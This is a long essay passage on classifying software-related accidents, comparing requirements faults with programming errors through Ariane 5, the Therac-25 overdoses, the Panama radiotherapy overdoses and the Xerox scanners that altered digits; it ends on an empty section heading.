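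The studies also count different things. The missile strike at Dhahran accounts for nearly all the deaths MacKenzie attributes to software errors, but it would be one incident in HSE's table. The recalls Wallace and Kuhn studied involved no deaths, and the errors Lutz studied were found in testing before launch. A type of error can be common in testing and rare in accidents because testers are good at finding it.

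Anyone who compiles a table with one "primary" cause per incident also has to choose which cause to list. Steve Shaw, an HSE inspector, told a conference about the regulator's study of around 100 serious incidents, and SOE, the engineers' society that reported his talk, quotes him as saying that "there is always more than one cause".

The loss of the first Ariane 5, a European rocket that veered off course and broke up in 1996, shows how much the choice matters. A number representing the rocket's horizontal speed grew too large for the space the program had for it, and the guidance computers shut down. Easterbrook (2005) sets out the reasons behind this as a chain of questions:

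- Why did nothing in the program handle the error? The engineers were trying to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent, and their analysis for the earlier Ariane 4 had shown that so large a number was physically impossible.
- Why had nobody changed the program for Ariane 5? They thought it unwise to alter software that had worked well.
- Why did tests of the unit miss the problem? Its requirements did not include Ariane 5's flight path.
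- Why did tests of the whole system miss it? Full testing seemed too difficult and expensive.

An investigator who stops at the overflow will blame a programming error, one who traces the failure back to the missing flight path will blame an inadequate requirement, and one who goes on to the cost of testing will blame a management decision. All three would be right, but they would put the rocket in different rows of a table of causes. Lutz avoided this problem by recording three levels for every error.

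Analysts have also classified the Warsaw overrun in several ways. The Polish commission blamed the crew's decisions and actions. Daniel Jackson uses it as an example of a requirement written in terms of wheel signals when it should have been about whether the aircraft was on the ground. The National Research Council uses it twice in one chapter, as an example of software that did not anticipate an unusual condition and of pilots losing track of which mode the automation was in. The accident could be counted under human error, requirements or interface design.

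Classifying an accident as human error can hide a fault in the design. *Sources of Failure*, a chapter on incident reporting from the University of Glasgow, describes operator error as a typical trigger for existing problems. An investigator can easily see the trigger, because somebody pressed a button and something went wrong. Thomas and Thimbleby prefer the term "use error" to "user error", because "user error" implies that the user was at fault.

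Thomas and Thimbleby describe a 2017 comparison of two electronic health record systems, in which one system led to more than three times as many errors as the other on the tasks studied. They calculate that the better system would have prevented 70 percent of the errors made with the worse one. An incident database might have listed all of these preventable errors as clinicians' mistakes. If the deaths MacKenzie counted followed a similar pattern, many of the 90 percent that involved human-computer interaction would be due to design faults. But a comparison of two systems on one set of tasks is weak evidence of how many.

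Hindsight, by contrast, makes specifications look worse than they were. After an accident, it is easy to write the sentence that would have prevented it, such as "the alarm must also sound if the supply valve is closed". The specification then looks inadequate because it lacked that sentence, but nearly every specification would be inadequate by this standard.

Only some omissions were careless. The ICI team that reviewed the emergency valves asked whether water could get into the control lines and got a wrong answer, given in good faith. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers keep discovering requirements for many complicated systems, including spacecraft, after the systems are in use. Counting these late discoveries as faults in the original specification means blaming its writers for things they had no way of knowing.

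### Is it virtually all accidents?

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT who has worked on software and safety for about forty years, makes the strongest claim about how often specifications are at fault. In her February 2020 column in *Communications of the ACM*, *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements" and that, of the hundreds she has seen, "none have involved erroneous implementation of correct, complete, and safe requirements".

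Accidents that fit are easy to find. The National Research Council describes one in which an American soldier in Afghanistan had entered the coordinates for an air strike into a satellite positioning device when he noticed that its battery was low. He changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The device was designed to reset the coordinates to its own position after a battery change, and the strike reportedly killed three soldiers. Checking the program against that design would not have prevented the accident.

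Leveson's evidence is long experience, not a published count with a sample and a method. Her view has wide support among specialists, but that support is also opinion and not data. The National Research Council's committee wrote that "by far the largest class of problems" comes from errors in gathering, recording and analysing requirements. It called this well known and gave no source. The figure just before it, 3 percent for bugs, is MacKenzie's, but his largest category was human-computer interaction and he had no category for requirements. Jackson, Millett and Thomas, who edited the committee's report, wrote in to complain that Leveson had misattributed an idea to them, but they also said that the report supported her arguments.

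HSE's figures do not support Leveson's "virtually all". HSE blamed specification for 44 percent of its incidents, and counting every change after commissioning as badly specified would raise the total only to 64 percent. But HSE was looking at control systems in general, and some of the other causes may have had nothing to do with software. MacKenzie's data support half of Leveson's claim, since programming errors caused few deaths. They support the other half only if most of the deaths in his largest category came from bad requirements, and that category includes organisational failings and plain mistakes as well as bad interfaces.

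Wallace and Kuhn's recall data are weak evidence against Leveson's claim, because her claim is about accidents and nobody came to serious harm in their sample. The data and her claim could both be right. Testers compare a program with its specification, so they tend to find the places where the two differ. They are much less likely to find a fault in the specification itself, so more of those faults will survive until somebody gets hurt. Lutz's contrast between safety-related and other errors fits this explanation, though testing caught all the errors Lutz studied.

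Her second sentence is harder to test, because an accident counts against it only if the requirements were "correct, complete, and safe", with no relevant gap. Michael Jackson attributed the Therac-25 radiotherapy accidents to fairly straightforward programming errors. Leveson investigated the same accidents in detail with Clark Turner and says she has never seen an exception, so she must classify them differently.

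A failure in California in 2004 raises the same difficulty. Controllers handling high-altitude traffic over the south of the state lost voice contact with their aircraft, and planes came too close together under the rules at least five times, though nobody died. The National Research Council's report attributes the failure to a bug that shut the system down when a timer reached zero. The aviation authority knew about the bug and had ordered a restart every 30 days, but staff had not carried one out. Most people would call this a programming error and a maintenance lapse, but somebody determined to find a requirements fault could ask whether anyone had written down how long the system should run without a restart. If that question is always allowed, no accident can refute the claim.

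Leveson also notes, in a paper for the *Journal of Spacecraft and Rockets*, that investigators implicated the software in several accident reports but never examined how it was developed. Such reports can't establish whether a programmer departed from the requirements or followed bad ones. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* discusses hindsight bias in a section on the role of operators, and people who look back at an accident can be just as unfair to whoever wrote the requirements.

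The later column in *Communications of the ACM*, by the developers of a hazard analysis method that Leveson created, makes the more modest claim that in "many, if not most" software-related accidents, the software did exactly what its specification required. The evidence above supports "many". None of these studies establishes "most", though it is plausible, particularly if bad interfaces count as bad requirements.

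Neither version applies to deliberate attacks. According to the National Research Council, the overwhelming majority of reported security vulnerabilities in software are implementation errors. A programming mistake that ordinary use would trigger once in a century may never hurt anyone by accident, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it at will.

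## What went wrong in medical devices that harmed patients?

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Michael Jackson blames programming errors, but Leveson and Turner think naming the errors explains very little. An accident in Panama in 2000 and 2001 is harder to classify, because the machine delivered exactly the treatment the hospital's physicists had set.

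Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), owned by the Canadian government, began selling the Therac-25 in late 1982, and eleven went into use. There was no official accident investigation. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, and warn that they could learn little about how AECL had developed the software.

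### One machine, two beams

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons and used them in two ways. To treat tissue near the skin, it sent the electrons directly into the patient, using magnets to spread the beam to a safe concentration. To reach deeper tissue, it fired the electrons at a target, which gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed an electron current about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did.

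A turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. The first position held the sweeping magnets, and the second held the target and filter. The third had a mirror and a lamp to show the operator where the beam would fall, and the beam was supposed to be off. The great danger was that the machine might produce the strong current for X-rays while the turntable was in the first or third position, with no target or filter between the beam and the patient.

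AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which kept the beam off unless the equipment was set correctly. For the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these with software checks. One programmer had written the software over several years, reusing some code from earlier models. AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure.

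A normal single treatment was about 200 rads, the unit then used for absorbed radiation. A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it. The Therac-25 overdoses were far larger than that, but they hit smaller areas of the body.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient | Fault found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, perhaps twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Not established |
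| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip | Not established |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Survived with minor disability after surgery | Not established |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months | Editing |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 when AECL recreated the fault | Died of the overdose after three weeks | Editing |
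| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications related to the overdose; already had terminal cancer | Counter |

### The eight-second edit

On 21 March 1986 an operator at the cancer centre in Tyler was entering a patient's prescription. She typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most patients had X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed return until the cursor was back at the bottom of the screen. The screen displayed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

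The software ran several routines at once, and they passed information to each other through shared variables. Leveson and Turner reconstruct what happened from AECL's explanation to the FDA:

1. When the cursor first reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, the software recorded that data entry was complete.
2. One routine read the prescription, chose the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
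3. The operator went back and changed "x" to "e". The routine was supposed to look out for edits while it waited for the magnets, but it did so only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared the flag after the first of several short delays. It missed the edit.
4. Another routine did pick up the new letter, and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
5. The operator returned to the command line before the eight seconds were up. The routine in charge of the beam found that data entry was complete and went on to the next stage with its X-ray settings.

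The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons. The software appears to have had no check that compared the two.

The fault appeared only when the operator typed quickly, which she had learned to do with practice. The machine had treated more than 500 patients at Tyler in two years without a serious accident. After this accident, AECL's engineers tested it for a day, could not make it fail, and reportedly said that it could not overdose a patient. Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and the machine overdosed that patient too. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce the fault. An AECL engineer still could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

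Physicists who used the Therac-20 wondered whether their machines had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, Frank Borger had noticed that whenever a new class of students started on the Therac-20, it blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week. The students were making odd mistakes and correcting them in odd ways, and Borger found that some of these sequences of edits triggered the bug that had killed the patients in Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance on that machine.

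### The counter that returned to zero

The last accident, at Yakima in January 1987, involved a different part of the program. The patient was due to receive a total of 86 rads. The operator had rotated the turntable to the mirror position to check how the patient was lying, and then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the treatment position.

While the machine was getting ready, a routine ran several hundred times. Each pass added one to a variable, and the software checked the position of the turntable if the result was not zero. But the variable occupied a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so adding one to 255 reset it to zero. As a result, the software skipped the check on every 256th pass.

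The operator gave the command at the moment the variable was zero. The software turned on the full beam with the turntable still in the mirror position, and the beam scattered off the steel mirror into the patient's chest. The console showed no dose. The machine paused after five or six seconds, and the operator told it to proceed.

AECL corrected the fault by setting the variable to a fixed number on each pass instead of adding one to it. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought the same fault had probably caused the 1985 accident at Hamilton, which AECL had blamed on a faulty switch.

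### Why the operators carried on

After the first overdose at Tyler, the machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on its side described this as a "dose input 2" error, and the hospital had no other document explaining it. An AECL technician later testified that the error meant the dose had been either too high or too low. Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to her book *Safeware*, adds that AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development work.

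The display also showed that the patient had received 6 units of radiation out of the 202 requested. Instruments called ion chambers measured the beam as a proxy for the dose. This beam was so concentrated that it saturated them, so their reading was too low when the dose was most dangerous.

The software treated the malfunction as minor, so it paused the treatment rather than suspending it. A suspension would have required the operator to reset the whole machine, but after a pause she could press "P" to proceed, up to five times. She pressed "P", and the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up to find help after feeling something like hot coffee on his back. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

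Her decision was ordinary for the job. The machine often stopped, usually for reasons unrelated to safety. She testified that it would often report a low dose rate, after which "you would turn the machine back on". A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 such faults on some days. The operator had also heard during her training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. At Hamilton, an operator had pressed "P" four times in a row because the display showed each time that the patient had received no dose.

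People learn to ignore warnings that nearly always prove harmless. The failure was partly in how people used the machine, but AECL had designed the messages, the pause and the "P" key, and all three worked as designed.

### Programming errors, or an unsafe machine?

Jackson's diagnosis fits the two faults that investigators identified. A safety check was skipped on every 256th pass, and the machine could set the beam according to a letter that the operator had already corrected. Nobody intended either behavior, and AECL could fix both without changing the machine's purpose.

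Michael Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, judges programming errors against a formal specification, but in 1986 an FDA reviewer complained of "an apparent lack of documentation on software specifications" at AECL. If there was hardly any written specification, we can judge the program only against what everyone would have agreed it ought to do. That seems enough to call the counter a mistake, but other features are harder to judge. For example, it isn't obvious whether a program that only paused after a dose fault was wrong or was doing what AECL wanted.

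Leveson and Turner acknowledge that coding errors were involved in the Therac-25 accidents, and write that this made the accidents unusual. Leveson's 2020 statement about "correct, complete, and safe requirements" is compatible with this only because the Therac-25 apparently had hardly any written requirements.

Their main argument is that fixing the latest bug is not enough to make the machine safe, because complex software will always contain another. The history of the Therac-25 supports this. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected one of the small switches that indicated the turntable's position. It could not reproduce the fault and told the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause, but it redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals that the new one was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude".

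Staff at Yakima ruled out the machine, partly because of AECL's figure, when a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip that December. They looked for other causes and X-rayed the heating pad she slept with, but its wires did not match the stripes. AECL told them that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. AECL already knew about the Hamilton injury and had received notice of a lawsuit over the one in Marietta.

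The Yakima accident of January 1987 is even stronger evidence that a safeguard can protect patients from a fault nobody knows about. By then AECL had worked out a correction for the editing fault, but it would not have fixed the counter. The larger package of changes that AECL had planned after the Tyler deaths included a circuit that would cut off the beam after a single pulse that was too strong, whatever the software fault. AECL had not yet installed the package. According to an internal FDA report, one of AECL's quality assurance managers said the package would have prevented the Yakima overdose.

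The FDA came to the same view. In February 1987 one of its directors wrote that AECL's correction might well fix the turntable problem, but that he was not convinced there were no other glitches that could cause serious injury. The agency already knew of two suspicious features. Some editing keys could start the beam if pressed at the wrong moment, and if a prescribed dose was very low, the software would substitute a different value without the operator's knowledge. The FDA had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The final list of changes, in July 1987, included the circuit that cut off the beam, an independent sensor for the turntable, and a rule that any fault in measuring the dose would suspend treatment.

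An engineer can call the counter a programming error and still want a circuit that limits the harm from the next error. Leveson and Turner therefore go too far when they write that, if software error was the cause, such accidents can be prevented only by writing perfect software or using none. Jackson's diagnosis concerns the kind of mistake the programmer made, while Leveson and Turner explain why that mistake could kill someone when the same code on a Therac-20 blew a fuse.

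The machine's specification also had gaps that bug-free code would not have closed. If a broken switch rather than a bug had left the turntable in the wrong place, the ion chambers would still have given a low reading, the display would still have reported an underdose, and the operator could still have pressed "P". Canadian regulators had seen part of this danger after the Hamilton accident, and in November 1985 they asked AECL to make the machine suspend treatment after a dose-rate fault. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could proceed, from five to three. The operator at Tyler pressed "P" only once, so the lower limit made no difference to her patient.

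*Therac-25 Accidents*, a December 2024 article in which a medical physicist describes the deaths of two patients, lists among the causes software bugs, a poor user interface, an obscure error message and the machine's failure to shut down permanently after detecting a serious problem. Only the bugs are implementation errors, since in the other respects the machine worked as AECL had designed it to.

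### Five blocks in Panama

The National Oncology Institute in Panama City treated about 1,100 patients with radiotherapy in 2000. Its only working external-beam machine was a cobalt unit that ran from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. Operators set how long the beam stayed on, and a separate program, the treatment planning system, calculated the time needed to give each patient the prescribed dose.

Doctors often place shielding blocks in the radiation beam to protect healthy tissue. Shielding part of the patient also reduces the radiation that scatters from there into the tumour, so the physicists had to enter the blocks into the planning program by tracing their outlines on a digitizing tablet. When calculating a full dose map, the program accepted at most four blocks for each beam direction, but some patients with cervical cancer needed a fifth.

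At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation but still used it in the treatment, knowing and accepting that the dose would be a few percent too low. In August 2000 they found what looked like a better method. They traced the inner edges of all the blocks in one loop and the outer edges in another, then entered the whole ring as if it were a single block. The program accepted this, and because it was also quicker, they began using it for patients with four blocks or fewer.

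The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), written by experts the agency sent at the government's request, traces the error to how physicists entered shielding blocks into the treatment-planning program. The calculated treatment time was essentially correct if a physicist traced the two loops outlining the blocks in opposite directions, but about twice as long as it should have been if both loops ran in the same direction. The program gave no warning, and the diagram on the screen looked the same as when the blocks had been entered properly.

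The institute used the new method for 28 patients before it discovered the problem in March 2001. By the time the experts arrived in late May, eight had died, at least five of them probably because of the radiation. The experts expected about three quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications, some of which might be fatal.

### What the hospital's checks could find

A second physicist at the institute signed each patient's chart after checking that the first had copied the computer's figures correctly. But nobody repeated the calculation by hand, so this check couldn't catch an error in the figures themselves. The physicists had compared the program with hand calculations when the institute installed it in 1993, but they didn't do so again when they changed how they entered the blocks.

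Outsiders also checked the institute. Since 1987, the IAEA had been mailing it small radiation detectors. The institute gave them a stated dose, and the IAEA measured what they had received. Over 16 checks, the measured dose averaged 1.016 times the stated one. Auditors also visited in February 2001, while the institute was still using the new method. They worked out treatments with the planning program, delivered them to a tank of water, and measured doses within 2.1 percent of the prescription.

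The auditors had tested beams with no blocks or with one. The institute had no written procedures for entering blocks, and nobody mentioned that the method had changed. The audit was accurate about everything it tested, but the hospital was giving some of its patients twice the prescribed dose at the time. A test with the shielding used for a typical cervical or prostate cancer patient would probably have exposed the error if the auditors had let the physicists enter the blocks in their usual way. If the auditors had entered the blocks themselves, one at a time, the result would have been correct.

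The patients' doctors noticed the trouble before any of these checks revealed it. In November 2000 they saw that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea, and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists checked the charts and found nothing wrong, presumably because they again assumed the computer's output was correct. More patients fell ill in December. The physicists began searching for the cause in February, found it in March, and confirmed it by measuring the dose in a tank of water.

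### Whose mistake was the doubled dose?

A simple explanation is that the physicists misused the program. The manual allowed four blocks, and they found a way around that limit and used it on patients without testing it first. On this account, the failure came from how they used a sound program, as with the paper shredder that caught a man's tie.

But the physicists had good reason to think the method was allowed, because the program accepted the outline, drew the right picture and returned an answer. According to the IAEA, the manual didn't explain how to trace the outlines of blocks, and users had little reason to guess that the direction of tracing mattered. If the program had rejected the double loop, the physicists would have been left with their earlier method and an error of a few percent.

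Jackson's formula helps to clarify the dispute. The requirement was that the patient should receive the prescribed dose. If the specification was to calculate the right treatment time for blocks traced one by one, the program may have met it. Meeting the requirement then depended on an environment assumption that users would always trace blocks that way, which became false in August 2000. If the specification covered any outline that the program accepted, the program failed to meet it because of an implementation error. Consultants from the MD Anderson hospital in Houston, who reproduced the error in April 2001, seem to have leaned towards the second reading. They couldn't fully explain the error, but suspected that the algorithm failed to account for scattered radiation when a user entered the data in a certain way.

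It is better to blame the assumption about users, because doing so points to a remedy that works on either reading. A designer who writes down "each outline encloses one block" can have the program reject any outline that breaks this rule. The experts similarly recommended that manufacturers make such software as foolproof as possible and have it display a warning whenever a user departed from the steps in the instructions.

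They also asked hospitals to test every change of procedure and to check the computer's treatment times by hand. Even a rough hand calculation can show that a time is twice what it should be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned American hospitals before the full findings were available. Its *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001) reminded them to ensure that the doses they gave matched the doctor's written prescription, whatever the planning system had calculated.

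### Measuring the dose itself

Patients' injuries revealed the overdoses in both cases, because no instrument had measured the dose patients received. The Therac-25's ion chambers came closest to doing this, but they failed at high doses. In Panama, the cobalt unit ran for the time the operators had set, and nothing compared the dose delivered with the prescription.

The IAEA recommends placing small detectors on the patient during treatment, which would catch a doubled dose whether it came from a bug, a misunderstood manual or a copying mistake. ICI likewise advised its plant engineers in 1979 to measure directly the property they wanted to know. The experts acknowledge that this requires equipment, calibration and above all training, which some countries would struggle to provide. The detectors would also have to work at doses far above normal, or they would fail as the ion chambers did.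 They can detect an overdose only after the patient has begun to receive it. In Panama, where doctors spread each treatment over several weeks, a warning on the first day would have left time to correct the rest. At Tyler the whole overdose took less than a second, so only something that cut off the beam automatically could have helped.

Jackson writes that nearly twenty-five years after the Therac-25, newer radiotherapy machines were involved in many more very similar incidents, and that software defects contributed to many of them. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, puts more weight on the design of the machines. She writes that in some of the later accidents, operators could not see the error messages or could not react to them, and investigators then blamed the operators. She also reviewed several newer safety-critical systems and found that some let an operator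 turn off the alarms without showing the next operator that they were off.

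## Why did office copiers change numbers and confuse their users?

The overdoses in Panama and at Tyler were discovered because patients fell ill, but a wrong number in a scanned document may never be noticed, particularly if it is as sharp and legible as the right one. On 24 July 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found such numbers in a building plan that a Xerox WorkCentre had scanned, as he describes in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*.

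Each room on the plan had a small box giving its floor area. In the scan, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres, while the much larger room next to it was labelled as 14. Cluley's *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents* shows two of the altered labels, which had changed from 21.11 and 17.42 to 14.13. Neither was smudged, and people noticed the error only because the labels did not fit the drawing.

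A 65 had become an 85 in a cost table scanned some weeks earlier. The error stood out because such tables normally list costs in ascending order. Kriesel then printed a page of numbers in small 7-point type, scanned it, and found that many of the sixes had turned into eights. He had switched off optical character recognition, which converts pictures of letters into text, so the machine only had to store a picture of the page.

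Xerox maintained that photocopying, printing and ordinary faxing were safe, because the machines handled those images differently. The fault affected scans that people saved as files or sent by email or internet fax. Anyone who printed an altered scan, as Kriesel did, would still get a wrong number on paper.

### How a 6 becomes an 8

A scanned page consists of millions of black and white dots, and storing each one separately takes a lot of space. The affected scans used JBIG2, an international standard for compressing black-and-white images. JPEG, the committee responsible for the standard, says in its *Overview of JBIG* that one aim is much higher compression "with almost no visible degradation of quality". *The Emerging JBIG2 Standard*, written when JBIG2 was still a draft, predicted compression ratios up to eight times those of existing standards if users accepted some imperceptible loss.

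Much of the saving comes from repetition. A page of English may contain the letter "e" hundreds of times, so a scanner can store one picture of an "e" and a list of the places where it belongs. The method, called pattern matching and substitution, works like this:

1. The software cuts the page into small images, often of one character each.
2. It compares each image with those it has already stored, and groups the ones that are similar enough.
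3. It keeps one image for each group and records where on the page to put it.
4. When somebody opens the file, their computer draws the stored image in all of those places.

A tolerance determines what counts as "similar enough". JBIG2 specifies how to read the finished file but lets manufacturers decide how to do the matching. Two scanners could therefore both produce valid JBIG2 files from the same page even if one of them changed the numbers.

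This invented example has far fewer dots than a real scan. The scanner has already stored an 8 from higher up the page and now reaches a 6.

```
 Stored 8      New 6
 . X X X .     . X X X .
 X . . . X     X . . . .
 X . . . X     X . . . .
 . X X X .     X X X X .
 X . . . X     X . . . X
 X . . . X     X . . . X
 . X X X .     . X X X .
```

The two images differ in three of their 35 pixels: two on the right, where the 6 is open, and one on the left of the middle row. Suppose the software treats images as the same if they differ in at most four pixels. It will group the 6 with the 8, discard the picture of the 6 and record only that the stored picture of the 8 also goes where the 6 was. Anyone who opens the file will see a clean 8 there, because it is a picture of a real 8 from the same page.

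A reader would at least have known to doubt a blurred digit. Kriesel could recognise the false eights on his test page because they had the small dent on the left side that real eights have and sixes lack.

With a stricter limit of two pixels, the scanner would keep the 6 and the 8 apart, but a 6 with three specks of dirt on it would no longer match a clean 6 and would have to be stored separately. The scanner could also still confuse the two digits if a smudge filled the two gaps on the right, because the 6 would then be only one pixel away from the 8. Higher resolution helps if the limit stays at four pixels, since doubling the resolution turns each pixel into four and the clean digits then differ in twelve.

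The lossless variant, called soft pattern matching, also groups similar images, but it stores their differences too. In the example, it would record the 8 and which three pixels to change, so the computer could reproduce the original 6 exactly. Putting a 6 in the wrong group would then waste a little space without altering the number. Kriesel could not see Xerox's code, but its machines seemed to him to have left out this correction.

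On the building plan, the machines seem to have matched pieces of the page larger than single digits, since 21.11 does not look like 14.13. In later tests, Kriesel and an engineer at Xerox agreed that whole numbers appeared to have been copied from one place to another, pixel by pixel. Perhaps two large pieces with a lot of white paper can count as similar even when their digits are quite different. Kriesel suggested that Xerox reduce the maximum size of the pieces.

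### A documented trade-off or a bug?

Kriesel reported the problem to Xerox on 25 July. Nobody he reached in Xerox support knew that the machines could substitute characters, and some staff were amazed when they reproduced the fault on their own devices. After a week without a solution, he published his findings, and people around the world wrote to tell him that their machines did the same.

On 6 August a reader told him about a small notice in the machine's settings. The scanner offered three quality levels: "normal", "higher" and "highest". On the administrators' web page, Xerox warned beside these options that with "normal" quality "character substitution errors may occur with some originals". It had printed similar warnings in the user manual, which was about 300 pages long.

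Francis Tse, a principal engineer at Xerox, gave the company's first public explanation the same day. He wrote that JBIG2 made extremely small files but had "inherent tradeoffs" at low quality and resolution. Rick Dastin, a corporate vice president, later confirmed in a reply to a customer under *Update on Scanning Issue* that Xerox had known numbers could change. He said the mode was useful for storing large numbers of low-quality images that people would only glance at, or for sending scans over slow connections. For important documents with numbers in them, Xerox expected most customers to use the factory setting, which was "higher", or a better one.

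Kriesel spoke to both men that evening and, for the moment, accepted their explanation. In *Conference call with Xerox* he wrote that the substitution was "no bug". He still objected to the name "normal", which would lead people to think the setting was good enough for ordinary work. Somebody at the company where he had first seen the errors must have changed the machine from the factory setting to "normal".

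On this account, the failure was a specification gap. The scanner did what Xerox had designed its "normal" setting to do. Xerox's environment assumption was that people who needed accurate numbers would choose another setting. The warning was meant to get them to do so, but only people who looked at the settings page saw it. An office worker who scanned an invoice might never see it, and neither would the customer who received the file. One Xerox customer commented on the company's blog that his machine, an affected model, did not show the warning at all.

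It is unclear how many people used the "normal" setting. Xerox believed the vast majority of customers kept the factory setting. Kriesel thought a great many did not, and cited the emails he was receiving, but people with the problem were the most likely to write to him. Xerox sold its machines through a decentralised network and had no complete list of customers, so it could not easily have checked.

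On 7 August Dastin wrote that customers "will not see a character substitution issue" at the factory settings. The next day a customer replied that he had tested two models and found substitutions even at the highest quality setting. Xerox looked at his images and answered that it was confident they showed something else.

Kriesel then ran his own tests on another model, the WorkCentre 7545. He used a resolution of 300 dots per inch. Xerox had defined its factory settings as "higher" quality with at least 200 dots per inch. He describes the results in *Xerox investigating latest mangling test findings* and *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545*.

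| Setting | What Xerox had told customers | What Kriesel's test found | Size of the test file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Characters may change | Numbers changed | 21 KB |
| Higher (factory setting) | Safe at 200 dots per inch or more | Numbers changed | 34 KB |
| Highest | Safe at 200 dots per inch or more | Numbers changed | 67 KB |

The page had already been printed and scanned once, which left tiny flaws all over it, so no two sixes should have looked exactly alike. In the new scans, whole groups of digits were identical to the last pixel, so the machine must have been reusing stored images. Kriesel sent his results from the "higher" setting to Tse before publishing them. Tse confirmed that Kriesel had chosen the settings correctly, and Xerox then saw the same errors on its own devices.

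On 11 August Dastin announced that the factory and highest settings made substitution much less likely but, "due to a software bug", did not eliminate it. According to Kriesel, the bug was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Xerox never published the faulty code.

The same wrong 8 could therefore have two different explanations, and the person holding the printed plan could not have told which was right. If the user had chosen "normal", the scanner was behaving as Xerox had designed and documented it, and philosophers disagree about whether that can count as a malfunction. If the user had chosen "higher", the scanner was not doing what Xerox said it would, which was an implementation error.

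Xerox's first explanation probably also made the second failure harder to find, because the company could attribute each new report of changed numbers to a wrong setting. The customer who tested two models on 8 August was apparently right, but Xerox told him that he was seeing something else. AECL had similarly assured the hospital at Yakima that the Therac-25 could not have caused a patient's burns.

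Even after admitting the bug, Xerox (2013) called substitution "unlikely" at the factory settings in a Q&A dated 13 August. The exception was "stress documents", meaning pages with some combination of small type, stray pixels, poor legibility and repeated scanning. This fits the invented example, in which dirt and low resolution bring a 6 closer to an 8. But Kriesel's digits, though small, were perfectly readable on paper, and building plans and cost tables often have small print.

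Xerox began releasing a software patch on 22 August, after Kriesel had tested it on his original pages. The patch removed pattern matching altogether, which addressed both the specification gap and the bug. Xerox had first planned only to disable the "normal" mode, which would have closed the gap but left the bug in place.

### What the patch could not repair

The patch could not restore scans people had already made. The scanner had thrown away the original picture of each replaced digit, so if the paper was gone too, nobody could recover the digit. Kriesel's account includes no case of a wrong number injuring anybody, although he worried about bridge plans and doses of medicine. A commenter on Xerox's blog reported supporting about 500 Xerox copiers for a large Canadian city and said the department that approved building designs used them to keep its records.

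Even a scan with every digit correct could now be poor evidence of what was on the paper. During the conference call, Kriesel told Tse that if he claimed a JBIG2 document was wrong, nobody could prove otherwise. Kriesel recalls that Tse agreed and called it "a probabilistic thing".

This matters most to organisations that scan documents and then destroy the originals. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a technical guideline for this practice. Johnson (2015) reports in *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content* that the BSI prohibited pattern matching and substitution from 16 March 2015, in rules that bound federal agencies. The rules did not name JBIG2, but they also banned soft pattern matching, the variant that stores the differences, so the ban was broader than the article's title suggests.

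The software company PDF Tools thought this was technically unnecessary, because lossless compression reproduces the image exactly and so cannot swap a 6 for an 8 (*Is JBIG2 soon banned?*). The company still sympathised with the BSI, because most users do not care about the difference between lossy and lossless settings. It removed the choice from its own product, which now uses only lossless compression.

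The BSI gives its reasons in the 2017 edition of the guideline. Inaccurate or faulty matching can change a document's meaning, for example by swapping characters. It adds that even a correct implementation cannot provide the necessary legal certainty, because nobody can reliably establish that the scan matches the original. Other lossy methods remain acceptable in principle.

The second reason is hard to defend for lossless matching, if the software really is lossless. The first is much stronger after the Xerox case. Customers who chose "higher" had also been promised that their numbers were safe, and their only practical check was to compare the scan with the paper. An agency that bans the whole technique gives up some compression, but it no longer relies on every manufacturer to write the correction step properly.

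### A copier that followed a plan

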